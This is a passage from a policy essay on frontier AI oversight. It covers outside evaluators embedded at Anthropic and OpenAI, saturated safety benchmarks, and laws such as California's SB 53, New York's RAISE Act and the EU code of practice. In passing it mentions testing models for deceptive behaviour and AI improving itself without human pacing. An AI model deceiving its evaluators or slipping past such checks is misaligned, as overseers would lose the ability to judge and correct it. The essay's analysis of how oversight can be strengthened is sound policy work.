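Two other internal checks cover procedure. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it has followed the policy's main procedural commitments. The reviewers would notice a late risk report but wouldn't assess whether a benchmark in it was still informative. Staff can also report suspected breaches anonymously, and the board gets an update every quarter. If Anthropic substantiates a breach that poses a material safety risk, it must tell the board and "may" tell the public. Staff have little to report if the policy is vague,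 so a precise saturation clause would also make anonymous reporting more useful.

### Evaluators inside the company

An outside evaluator can judge a test only by seeing how the company runs it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model shortly before release isn't enough, because the most severe risks may arise while the company is using the model internally, and many depend on its monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Apollo tests models for deceptive behaviour and wants to become an embedded evaluator itself. It points out that the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose in development long before the stage when such tests are run.

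Anthropic's arrangement with METR, which began in October 2026, goes beyond testing a finished model. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture.

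Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrowly defined investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact | |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

METR's terms with Anthropic have improved. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't public. Now it can require only narrowly defined redactions, and METR can dispute them in public without revealing what they cover. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish, though a source said Anthropic had since become more open.

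SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report, has weaker rights, and Anthropic has to approve what it publishes. Anthropic's biology benchmarks for the higher threshold are largely saturated, so an independent verdict on the evidence would be especially valuable there. Reuters reports that Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review. Anthropic should grant both before SecureBio has unwelcome findings to report.

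On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment to give evaluators an employee's level of access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of that promise. He adds that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling a weaker promise made to the White House.

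In both companies the evaluators can criticise a decision but can't make it. The companies also choose their evaluators, which experts quoted by Reuters see as a threat to independence. Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between the evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. If that succeeds, the evaluators will know that a test has stopped working about as early as the staff do. Their contracts should then let them publish, without redaction, whether each test the company relies on can still rule out that a model has reached the test's threshold. A list of tests marked "yes" or "no" would hardly help a competitor.

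### What the law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk and to comply with it. They must describe how they set thresholds, test for them and use outside assessors. They may amend the framework, but must publish any material change with a justification within 30 days. The state's attorney general enforces the law and can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

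SB 53 therefore makes a company's promises binding but doesn't specify what they should be. A good saturation clause would be enforceable, but a framework could lawfully omit one. The law does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that knew a test was worthless and still presented it as reassuring could be breaking the law. A company that was honestly mistaken would probably not be liable, because the law exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith.

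The law also may not bind a company to its best-known framework. Anthropic's policy is voluntary, and the company meets the requirements of laws such as SB 53 through separate compliance frameworks. Calvin calls Anthropic's compliance framework a weaker alternative and says it contains no binding provisions on internal use of models. If he is right, the attorney general can enforce little in it on automated AI research, where most of the risk arises inside the company. A company could fix this most simply by copying its saturation clause into the framework it publishes under the law.

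New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's model. The act requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Incident reporting is useful when a model does something visibly dangerous, but a benchmark can stop being informative without any incident.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to a rule about uninformative tests. Companies that sign it define tiers of risk by measurable capabilities and leave a safety margin for uncertainty, including the possibility that testers failed to draw out a model's full ability. They may proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable with that margin. On CoBench, a margin of 10 points would lower the mark from 85% to 75%. Once a model scores above the mark, a margin can't replace the evidence the test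 used to provide, but the company still has to show in some other way that the risk is acceptable.

Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding. The European Commission's AI Office can investigate companies and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As in California, the company first judges its own risk, but in Europe a regulator can question the substance of that judgement.

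The US federal government has so far relied on companies' promises. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, companies including Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored its evaluators would be embarrassed but not penalized.

Amodei proposed in November that legislation should make developers assess their risks, require models to be tested and audited, place outside evaluators inside companies, limit speed so that AI doesn't improve itself entirely on its own, and pace frontier development more generally. Requiring embedded evaluators would give METR a right to the position that Anthropic now grants it as a favour. The speed limits would need the most care, because a limit triggered by a measured level of automation would, like Anthropic's own threshold, depend on tests that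 can stop being informative.

A draft bill that Anthropic had earlier shared with a few congressional offices is more specific about who decides. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, explained that the Commerce Department would ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards. An independent evaluator's assessment would support the request. The bill would also override some state laws, which Cimino defended as acceptable only in exchange for a very strong federal standard. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that the draft did not provide one, and Calvin thought it set an enormously high bar for the government.

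The draft bill has the outside judge that every voluntary framework lacks, but as Cimino describes it, the burden of proof is on the government. When tests have saturated, nobody can prove that a model is dangerous or that it is safe, so the government would usually lose and the court would let the model through. A better bill would require the developer of any model trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power either to show an independent evaluator that its evidence still rules out the model having reached the threshold, or to apply that threshold's safeguards.
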